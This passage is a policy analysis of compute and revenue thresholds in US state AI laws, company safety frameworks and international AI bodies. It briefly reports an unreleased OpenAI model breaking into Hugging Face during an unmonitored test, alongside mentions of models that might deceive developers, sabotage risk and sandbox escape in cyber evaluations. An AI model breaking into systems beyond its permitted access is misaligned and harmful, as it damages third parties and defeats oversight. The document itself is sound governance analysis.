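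### From the executive order to SB 1047

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required companies to tell the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. The Commerce Department was supposed to set its own thresholds and update them regularly, and the order's numbers applied until it did. No publicly known model had reached 10^26 at the time, so the order was aimed at the next generation. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the department had changed the thresholds.

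In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The bill covered a model if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered models made by fine-tuning (further training) a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

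The cost condition would have changed the bill's reach without a new vote. Renting the chips for 10^26 FLOP costs about $140 million, ten times the cost of reaching the EU's threshold. If the amount of compute a dollar buys keeps growing by 49% a year, that cost will fall below $100 million within a year. From then on, the cost condition would have determined which models the bill covered. After four years, $100 million would buy about 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP. The effective threshold would have risen as hardware got cheaper, though more slowly than the largest training runs have grown.

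SB 1047 also had a strong update rule. A state agency would have reset both compute thresholds by regulation every year from 2027, with the approval of a new nine-member Board of Frontier Models. One seat was for someone from the AI industry, but no member could have a financial interest in a company the board regulated. If the agency missed its first deadline, the original thresholds would have stayed in force.

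Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), he objected to the bill's focus on the largest and most expensive models because smaller ones might prove "equally or even more dangerous". A year later he signed a law that kept the same compute threshold and added an exemption for companies with lower revenue. The new law imposed much lighter duties, which probably mattered more to him than the threshold.

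### Two numbers in three states

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. The New York amendment (New York State Senate, 2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat the definitions in the California act (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) almost word for word.

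A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes fine-tuning and other later training, so a developer can't stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages. A *large frontier developer* is a frontier developer that had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, counting companies under common control.

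Large frontier developers must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model's abilities could cause a catastrophe. The acts define a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. These developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

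Suppose a company had $400 million in revenue last year and trains a model on 2 × 10^26 FLOP. It is a frontier developer in all three states, but not a large one. In 2027 it would have these duties:

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish basic facts about each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
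| Report an incident that puts lives at imminent risk | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Protect safety staff who report dangers | Yes | Not in the act | Yes |
| Publish and follow a safety framework | No | No | No |
| Register with the state and help fund oversight | Not in the act | No | No |

The basic facts include the model's release date, languages and intended uses, but not its risks. Even the duties that do apply have little force, because the civil penalties in all three acts apply only to large frontier developers. If the company hid an incident, it would break the law but face no fine under the acts.

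If the company's revenue passes $500 million, it becomes a large frontier developer at the start of the following year. It could then owe up to $1 million per violation in California. In New York and Illinois, the maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois would also require a yearly independent audit, starting in 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies, whichever is later. Neither California nor New York requires audits, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out.

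The same company would have faced much heavier duties under SB 1047, because its training run would cost about $280 million and the bill did not consider revenue. Its model exceeds the EU threshold twenty times over, so the AI Act presumes it has systemic risk.

### Why legislators added a revenue threshold

According to its findings, SB 53 is meant to follow the frontier of AI "while avoiding burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". The revenue threshold also limits the effect of the compute threshold going out of date. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) predicts that more developers will pass 10^26 operations as computing improves, but those below the revenue threshold will have only the basic duties.

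However, a company that can spend $140 million or more on a training run is not small. In practice, the revenue threshold mainly helps companies with plenty of investment and few sales. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up co-founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. If such a company trained a model above 10^26 FLOP, it would have only the basic duties in all three states. Universities need protection more, but a direct exemption can provide it, as New York's does for academic research.

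In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a policy research institute, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan made a better argument for regulating companies instead of individual models. Many risks depend on how a company works, including how it guards its model weights and what it lets unreleased models do. Rules for the whole company would also still apply if its systems improved without a larger training run, for example by reasoning longer at run time.

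This argument favors a spending threshold over a revenue threshold. Spending on AI research rises while a company is building a dangerous model, whereas revenue may come only after release, or never. According to the Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, a Michigan bill bases its threshold on company spending and has no compute threshold. The drawback is that outsiders can't easily check a private company's research budget, and companies would argue about which costs count as AI research.

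Bommasani and colleagues, whose report Newsom commissioned after the veto, were wary of thresholds based on general company features such as size, because a small AI company can have a large influence. They compared possible thresholds by how early a developer can know whether it is covered, how easy the quantity is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. Revenue is easy to measure, but a company may not know its yearly total until after the model is out. Compute is known earlier but is harder for outsiders to verify. They favoured combining compute with other measures. LawAI, a legal research institute, similarly treats compute as a first filter in its comments, *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025).

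The state laws combine compute and revenue thresholds, but neither measures what a model can do, and models trained below 10^26 FLOP keep becoming more capable. In SB 53's findings, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that more legislation may then be needed.

### Ways around the numbers

A company can't avoid the revenue threshold by moving its AI work into a subsidiary, because the acts count the combined revenue of all companies under common control. An investor's revenue counts only if the investor controls the developer, however much it has invested.

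None of the acts defines "gross revenues", so developers could disagree with regulators about what to count. Suppose a cloud company sells $600 million of access to a developer's model and keeps a quarter of the money. The developer counts as large if it records the full $600 million as revenue and the cloud company's share as a cost, but not if it records only the $450 million it receives. Accounting rules limit this choice, though the correct figure depends on the details of the contract.

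Using the previous year's revenue also temporarily exempts fast-growing companies. A developer that earns $300 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 won't have to publish a safety framework until 2028. Companies in ordinary industries rarely grow this fast, but some AI companies have.

Distillation offers a way around the compute threshold. The acts count the compute used for the developer's own training and later modifications. They don't mention the compute a teacher model uses to produce training data, though the EU's recitals do. The RAISE Act originally had a clause for smaller models derived from large ones, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) shows, but the amended version has none.

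It is also unclear whether a company that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a frontier developer. The definition of a frontier model counts the computing used in the original training run, which suggests a small amount of fine-tuning could produce a new frontier model. But the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing that "the person has used", which suggests the company would have to use 10^26 operations itself. SB 1047 avoided this problem with a separate threshold for fine-tuning.

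### From binding updates to advice

The legal power to update the numbers has become weaker since 2023:

| Measure | Money threshold | Who reviews the numbers | Can the reviewer change them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2023 (revoked) | None | Commerce Department, regularly | Yes |
| SB 1047, 2024 (vetoed) | $100 million training cost, indexed to inflation | Government Operations Agency, yearly from 2027 | Yes for compute, with the board's approval |
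| California SB 53 | $500 million revenue | Department of Technology, yearly from 2027 | No, advises the legislature |
| New York RAISE Act | $500 million revenue | Office in the Department of Financial Services, yearly from 2028 | No, advises the governor and legislative leaders |
| Illinois SB 315 | $500 million revenue | Emergency management agency, yearly from 2029 | No, advises the governor and legislature |

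An earlier version of SB 53 would have let California's attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covered. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, legislators removed this power in September 2025 to address opponents' concerns. Orrick describes the resulting law as "designed to evolve", but its reviews only produce recommendations, and the existing thresholds continue to apply unless the legislature changes them.

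California's review is still the most specific of the three. The department must consider all three definitions every year, while the New York and Illinois agencies only have to include recommended changes "if any". It must also aim for definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that let developers know early whether they are covered. According to the committee's analysis, the department can also recommend criteria other than compute and revenue, such as a model's abilities. This follows Bommasani and colleagues' advice to provide a way to replace the metric itself.

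Unlike California's department, New York's office can issue regulations to implement the act, and it may consider additional reporting requirements. It could probably clarify by regulation how to count revenue or compute, but an agency normally can't replace a number in the statute that way. New York can therefore increase the duties of companies above the thresholds more easily than it can move the thresholds.

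The first Californian recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* invited public comments until June 2026, and the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in the state's register of agency reports, listed no completed review as of August. SB 53 lets companies write their own standards, but in November 2026 the state released next steps on mandatory safety standards, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The choice of thresholds may therefore soon matter more, since a company just above one could have to meet state standards rather than write its own.

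GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), the summary of a report on implementing SB 53, presents the law as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Developers must report incidents involving models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but the law only encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving smaller models, and other developers have no reporting duty. The state will therefore learn much more about the models it already covers than about whether the threshold is too high.

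Copying the same threshold made compliance simpler, but it also gave the three states a reason not to change it separately. If California lowered its threshold to 10^25 FLOP, companies would have to follow different definitions in different states, and they would lobby against the change on that ground.

### Lobbying over the numbers

Legislators have been willing to change the revenue thresholds. The September 2025 amendments to SB 53 raised the threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped independent audits. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. Several trade associations still opposed the bill or asked for further changes, while Anthropic supported it.

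New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with no revenue threshold. It covered developers that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. Technology companies pressed for changes, as Andrews describes in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*. In November a political fund backed by AI investors announced it would campaign against Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the state assembly, who was running for Congress.

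Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after legislative leaders promised to amend it. The National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026) explains that the text she signed still based its threshold on computing costs. The amendment she signed in March 2026 introduced the $500 million revenue threshold. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, it also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, and for later violations from $30 million to $3 million.

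The change from cost to revenue exempted the $400 million company in the example from most of the act. It did not help the largest developers, which are far above either threshold, but they gained from the lower penalties and from similar rules in both states. This may help explain why OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill, as the Daily Herald reports, even though it added audits.

### Federal override

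Congress could replace all three laws with a national standard. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, shortly before Hochul signed the RAISE Act, President Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI laws, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. He told the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and asked officials to propose legislation to override them. An executive order can't repeal a state statute by itself, and by early December 2026 Congress had not passed a law overriding the state laws.

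Supporters of a national standard are right that it could be easier to update. Changing the 10^26 threshold in all three states would take three separate laws, while a federal agency with the power to set thresholds could change it with one regulation. But if Congress wrote the number into a statute and kept the power to change it, the threshold could become as hard to change as the limit on exported computers, which Congress kept in law after the officials in charge had asked to abandon it. A federal law that overrode the state laws without setting its own threshold would leave no American threshold to update.

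Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must align its recommendations with any federal definition that is consistent with the state law's purposes. If Congress adopted a higher threshold without overriding state law, the department would have to decide whether following it served those purposes, and the legislature would still have to approve any change.

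## Capability tiers in AI companies' safety frameworks

The American state laws require large AI developers to publish a safety framework, but each company sets its own thresholds. Most companies use capability tiers, which depend on what a model can do, not on how much computing went into it. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research centre GovAI.

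A company can change its tiers much faster than a legislature can change a statute. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and one designated officer propose a change, and the board approves it after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic can publish the new version on the day it takes effect. Tiers like these are unlikely to become too rigid, but there is a risk that a company will move a tier just as one of its models is about to reach it.

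### From a dangerous ability to a safeguard

A tier starts with a *threat model*, an account of how someone could use a model to cause a disaster, or how the model could cause one itself. The company works out which ability would make this possible, and that ability becomes the threshold. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) then works as follows:

1. OpenAI runs automated tests on a version of the model that rarely refuses requests. It decides beforehand which scores would suggest that the model has reached the tier.
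2. If the scores are high or unclear, experts can investigate further, for example with laboratory studies.
3. A group of senior staff, the Safety Advisory Group, judges whether the model has reached the tier and recommends safeguards. The company's leaders make the final decision.
4. At the "High" tier, OpenAI must protect the model from theft during development and have adequate safeguards against misuse before releasing it. At the "Critical" tier, it needs safeguards against severe harm during development too.

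Anthropic calls its sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. The third, ASL-3, includes filters that block dangerous answers, controls on who can bypass the filters, and security against theft of the model's weights. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. DeepMind also sets lower alert thresholds, which are meant to give warning before a model reaches those levels.

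| Tier for biological or chemical weapons | What the model can do | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, existing types of weapon | "Significantly help" people with basic technical training make and use them | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 |
| Anthropic, new types of weapon | Stand in for one of the few hundred leading specialists a well-funded team would need | Apply such protections to a wider range of uses |
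| OpenAI, High | Give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats | Secure the model, and add safeguards before release |
| OpenAI, Critical | Help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or make a threat without human help | Halt development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, first level | Help groups with modest resources enough to add to the expected harm on a severe scale | Secure the model, and argue before release that the safeguards are adequate |

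The word "counterfactual" means that OpenAI compares the model with what people could do without it, using the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's baseline for its new weapons tier is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. These baselines are deliberately fixed, because if a company compared each model only with the one before, every step could look small. Ten models that each made a task 20% easier would together make it about six times easier (1.2^10), but each might fall below the threshold.

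### Anthropic's revisions

Anthropic's models stayed at the second level, ASL-2, from 2023 until May 2025.

| Version | Added or tightened | Loosened or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | First tiers, with an implied duty to pause | – |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Threshold for automating AI research | Three-month interval between full tests became six; ability to spread autonomously no longer triggered ASL-3 |
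| 2.1, March 2025 | Threshold for helping state weapons programmes; research threshold split in two | Promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | – | ASL-3 no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Risk reports every three to six months; public safety goals | Unilateral commitment to pause; lower research threshold; future security commitments |

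Some of the 2024 changes followed lapses by Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) admits in its public revision log that it finished one round of tests three days late. It then doubled the interval between tests, explaining that short deadlines led to rushed and weaker testing. It also dropped a rule requiring a safety margin of six times a model's effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods), because its tests couldn't measure such a margin.

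On 22 May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections as a precaution. It had not established that the model could give dangerous help with weapons, but it could no longer rule this out as it had for earlier models. Eight days earlier, it had dropped the requirement that ASL-3 protections withstand sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that this was more likely to result from someone bypassing the filters than from an employee stealing the weights. The reasoning is plausible, but the change made the standard easier to meet just before Anthropic had to apply it.

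The same thing happened on a larger scale in February 2026. The older policy had a threshold for models that could do the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. If a model crossed it, the company would have to make an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk that the model would pursue harmful goals of its own. On 10 February Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy removed the threshold. But Anthropic had already promised a report on sabotage risks for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and it published one for Opus 4.6.

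### The commitment to pause

PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the first version of the policy, which required Anthropic to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind. Version 3.0 keeps a commitment to delay in only two situations, both involving models that could largely automate AI research. The first is when Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can show that it has contained the risk. Anthropic may still choose to pause at other times.

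Anthropic justifies the change by citing a collective action problem. It argues that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace, and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. It acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". The older policy's strongest security standard, meant to keep out hackers working for powerful states, is now only a recommendation to the whole industry.

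The earlier commitment was also weaker than many people had thought. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", but a footnote in the 2024 version extended this to any case in which a rival was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of the policy, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself.

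A strict rule can also distort the measurement it depends on. Williams and Freund explain that a company has a reason to conclude that its model hasn't reached a tier when reaching it would require expensive safeguards or even a pause. They were initially negative about version 3.0 but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic was unlikely to keep. They still worry that a report admitting unacceptable risk will attract much less attention than a halt to training would have, and that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports.

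### A threshold that is hard to define

Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated AI research four times since adding it in October 2024, most recently in July 2026. A model now meets the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, probably because of automation.

The second condition is more demanding than it sounds. If bigger training runs and better methods together normally multiply a model's effective compute by nine each year, doubling the rate means fitting two years of progress into one, which would multiply effective compute by 81 (9 × 9).

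The July revision settled that the threshold is not met if AI tools only offset a slowdown in ordinary progress. For example, if effective compute would have grown threefold a year without AI tools, and those tools kept it at ninefold, AI would have doubled the rate of progress, but progress would be no faster than before. Anthropic wants to catch the start of runaway self-improvement, and it sees steady progress as a reason to expect more steady progress. However, this means AI could take over much of the research without triggering the tier.

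### OpenAI reaches its highest tier

OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its framework in December 2023, with four levels from low to critical. The April 2025 revision removed the two lower levels, stopped tracking persuasion as a catastrophic risk and made AI self-improvement a separate category. OpenAI judged at the time that none of its models could pose severe risks, even without safeguards, but that it was "on the cusp" of building some that could. It first treated a model as High for biology in July 2025 and for cybersecurity in February 2026.

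The 2025 revision also added a clause that lets OpenAI lower its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. The clause is partly reasonable, because a safeguard achieves little if people can get the same help elsewhere. But it makes OpenAI's minimum standard depend on the other developer's, and if that standard is very low, OpenAI can exceed it without doing much.

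OpenAI's framework required the company to "halt further development" of any model that reached the Critical tier until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model got that far. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model still in development.

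By then OpenAI was also dealing with a security incident in which an unreleased model other than Astra had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do. A capability tier offers little protection if its safeguards start only after someone has recognised that a model has the capability.

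In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for its latest models. It kept its largest planned run on hold, continued smaller ones and said it would revise the framework. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted the large run on 28 August, once new security requirements were in place, and placed Astra in the Critical tier on 1 September. It released the model with its *Safety overview* (2026) on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

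The tier affected OpenAI's actions. The company estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) notes that OpenAI at first gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities, and warned that the safeguards might stop legitimate work. But OpenAI paused only part of its development. It can argue that it met the framework's requirement by specifying stronger safeguards before resuming the largest run. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the framework contained no Critical standard to compare the safeguards with.

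OpenAI has published parts of a new approach since then. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, proposed that developers document why a training run is safe before continuing it, and OpenAI said in it that it was working on a framework for this. *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November and outlined safeguards from research to release. There is no sign that OpenAI had finished the revised framework by early December. Who would carry it out is also disputed. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, which OpenAI denies.

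### Google DeepMind's levels

Google DeepMind introduced its framework in May 2024 and revised it in February and September 2025. The February version added recommended security levels and an approach to models that might deceive their developers. DeepMind also warned in that version that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. OpenAI added its clause about rivals two months later. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks, but DeepMind judged that it had not reached the critical level.

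The September version added a level for harmful manipulation, meaning a model's ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour in dangerous ways. OpenAI had dropped its persuasion category five months earlier. The two companies had access to much the same research, so a framework's list of dangers depends partly on which company writes it.

### Whether tiers move when they begin to bind

Critics say that companies revise a tier when it is about to constrain them. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many outsiders regard version 3.0 as a broken commitment, and that some now consider such promises worthless. The timing of Anthropic's revisions supports the critics. The company lengthened its testing interval after missing a deadline, narrowed ASL-3 a few days before using it, and dropped the lower research threshold when it could barely rule out that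 a model had crossed it.

Timing alone doesn't prove bad faith, because a company learns most about a safeguard when it has to build it, so honest corrections also tend to come just before a tier takes effect. Both companies have also applied tiers against their own commercial interests. Anthropic activated ASL-3 without proof that it had to, and OpenAI placed Astra in a tier that restricted a major product.

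Companies have mostly kept their commitments about existing safeguards, and Anthropic promises to keep its ASL-3 protections or replace them with equally strong ones. They have been much more willing to drop demanding promises about future models. A developer can reasonably conclude that a promise from 2023 was unrealistic, but when it drops that promise, the public learns that the strictest tiers are provisional until a model gets near them.

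### Tests that stop telling models apart

A tier can also go out of date while its definition stays the same, because the tests used to assess it *saturate*. Once models solve nearly every problem in a test, scores have little room to rise, so the test can't measure how much better the next model is.

Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected contamination, meaning the model might have seen the answers during training. It built a replacement test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than OpenAI's previous model, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

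Small replacement tests are imprecise. If a model solves 10 of 20 problems, its true success rate on problems of that kind could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 72%. Such a result can reveal a large jump in ability, but it can't show whether a model is just above or just below a threshold. OpenAI therefore also relied on experts. In their assessments, Astra broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system. This is strong evidence of a dangerous ability, but the tier refers to "many" such systems, and someone still has to decide how many are enough.

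Anthropic has had the same trouble with research ability. According to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report released with it, the model had saturated most of the automated tests for this threshold. The decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. The employees knew the model well, but their company would have faced extra duties if they had said yes.

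Tests must keep getting harder to challenge new models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, based on how long they take skilled people. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length was doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software-based tasks, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. At that rate, the length would grow about tenfold in a year (2^(12 ÷ 3.6)), and a test would then need tasks of around 270 hours to challenge the models. Its designers would have to pay skilled people to work for weeks on a single task to find out how long it takes.

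Anthropic has responded by no longer naming the tests or the exact safeguards for future tiers. It says developers should instead make a "strong argument" that they have contained the risk. An argument doesn't saturate as a test does, and it can be updated with new evidence, but outsiders can't check it as easily as a number.

### What outside rules require when a framework changes

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice has the most detailed rules on updates. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories must define measurable tiers based mainly on capabilities, and at least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. They must then do the following:

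- estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far, and give their assumptions
- assess the framework at least every 12 months after a model goes on the market, and sooner if a serious incident or near miss suggests that it is inadequate
- record how and why they changed it, with a version number and date
- give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming a new version.

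The forecasts are the most useful part because safeguards take time to build. OpenAI went from its first High model in cybersecurity to its first Critical one in about seven months. A company that expects such a short interval has to start work on the next tier's safeguards almost as soon as it reaches the current tier. If its forecast turns out badly wrong, the AI Office also has a reason to doubt its later forecasts.

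Signatories also promise to proceed with a model only if they find its risks acceptable. This promise resembles the commitment Anthropic dropped, and it makes no exception for what competitors do. But each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it could still relax them if it explained the change to the AI Office.

The Code itself could go out of date. The experts who chaired its drafting recommended reviewing it about every two years, with emergency updates in exceptional cases. They also wanted the Commission to revisit the compute threshold.

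California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to review their frameworks every year and, within 30 days of making a material change, to publish the new version and a justification. Regulators can fine a company that doesn't follow its published framework, but they can't require it to keep a tier that it has properly removed.

Companies have also separated their legal compliance frameworks from their voluntary ones. Anthropic has a compliance framework separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI (2026) published its own, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, in May. It explains that OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds. The separation lets a company promise more than the law requires, and also lets it weaken the voluntary document without necessarily changing the one that regulators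 enforce.

None of these rules solves the competition problem that Anthropic gave as its reason for retreating. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers agree on common thresholds and show that their safeguards work before crossing each one. The proposal left undecided what the first threshold would be and what evidence developers would need to pass it, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Common tiers would make it harder for one company to move a threshold to suit its next model. But the companies would need a procedure for changing the tiers together, and each would have a reason to block changes that hurt it.

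## Seats in international AI bodies

Shared thresholds for AI would need an institution to set and revise them, and governments would have to agree on who sits on it. Today's international AI bodies mostly give advice, and they either treat states equally or limit how many members each country can have. Several older, more powerful organisations reserve seats for leading states, and some have waited decades to update those seats.

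### The UN's scientific panel

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI summarises research in a yearly report but doesn't prescribe policy. Its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), gives it forty members, who serve three-year terms as individuals, not as government representatives. No more than two members (5%) can have the same nationality or affiliation, so the panel must include at least twenty nationalities.

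The UN Secretary-General holds an open call and proposes all forty members of the scientific panel on AI, and the General Assembly appoints them. António Guterres said the first group came from more than 2,600 candidates (*Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*). The United States and Germany have two members each, according to IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*. LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the Assembly approved the list by a large majority in February 2026, although the United States strongly objected.

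Each country has a fixed limit of two seats, regardless of its share of AI research. Members count towards the limits for both their country of citizenship and their employer. An Indian citizen at an American company therefore takes one of India's two seats and one of the company's, but none of the United States'. As a result, a country with many foreign researchers can have more influence than its two seats suggest.

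The resolution's rule for choosing the panel's co-chairs could also go out of date. One must be from a developed country and one from a developing country, but the resolution doesn't define either group. Countries can move between them, as South Korea did in 2021 when the UN's trade and development body reclassified it as developed.

The General Assembly can change all this with another resolution, which no national parliament has to ratify. It may decide whether to continue the panel's terms of reference at its session starting in September 2027, before the first members' terms end in February 2029. The resolution doesn't say what happens if the Assembly makes no decision.

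### The EU's three bodies

The EU's AI Act created a board of national officials, a panel of scientists and a forum for companies and civil society. The table draws on the European Commission's *Article 65* and *Article 67*, which reproduce the Act, and on *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which governs the scientific panel. The number of forum members comes from the EU's fundamental rights agency (FRA, 2026).

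| Body | Members | Term | How it shares places | Who can change the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Board | 27 national representatives | Three years, renewable once | One per member state | Parliament and Council, by amending the Act |
| Scientific Panel | Up to 60 experts | Two years, renewable | Normally one to three from each EU country, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway; at least four-fifths from these countries together | The Commission, by amending its regulation |
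| Advisory Forum | 174 appointed and five permanent | Two years for appointed members, with extensions | Balance between commercial and non-commercial interests | The Commission for appointed members; Parliament and Council for permanent ones |

The Scientific Panel has the most direct connection to the compute threshold, because it can alert the AI Office to dangerous models, including those below 10^25 FLOP. An alert needs a majority of the panel's members, which is 31 votes now that the Commission has filled all 60 places. If every eligible country has a suitable applicant, the national minimum takes up 30 places. At most 12 can go to people from the rest of the world, including the United States, Britain and China, where many of the leading AI researchers work.

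The Commission can relax the national limits if they would leave the panel without important expertise, and it sets the panel's size for each term according to the expected workload. This makes the panel easy to update. But the Commission also appoints the experts who are supposed to alert its own AI Office, so it could choose people unlikely to cause it trouble.

The AI Board can change its internal procedures more easily than its membership. A procedural change needs a two-thirds majority, or 18 of the 27 representatives. On 18 November 2026, the Board endorsed new rules under which members elect a chair for two years, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Ireland chaired that meeting because it held the EU's rotating presidency.

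### The network of safety institutes and China's new organisation

The international network of AI safety institutes, through which government bodies work together on testing AI, has no seats to allocate, and membership depends on agreement among governments rather than a ranking. Its ten founding members in November 2024 were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The founders included Kenya, which had no frontier developer, but not China, which had several. The network can change quickly because it has no treaty. In December 2025 it renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

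China has set up a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is open to any state. Representatives of 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). By November it had 38 founding members, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026), but it was not yet fully operating. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, as Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports. China was the first country to ratify the agreement, which takes effect after three ratifications.

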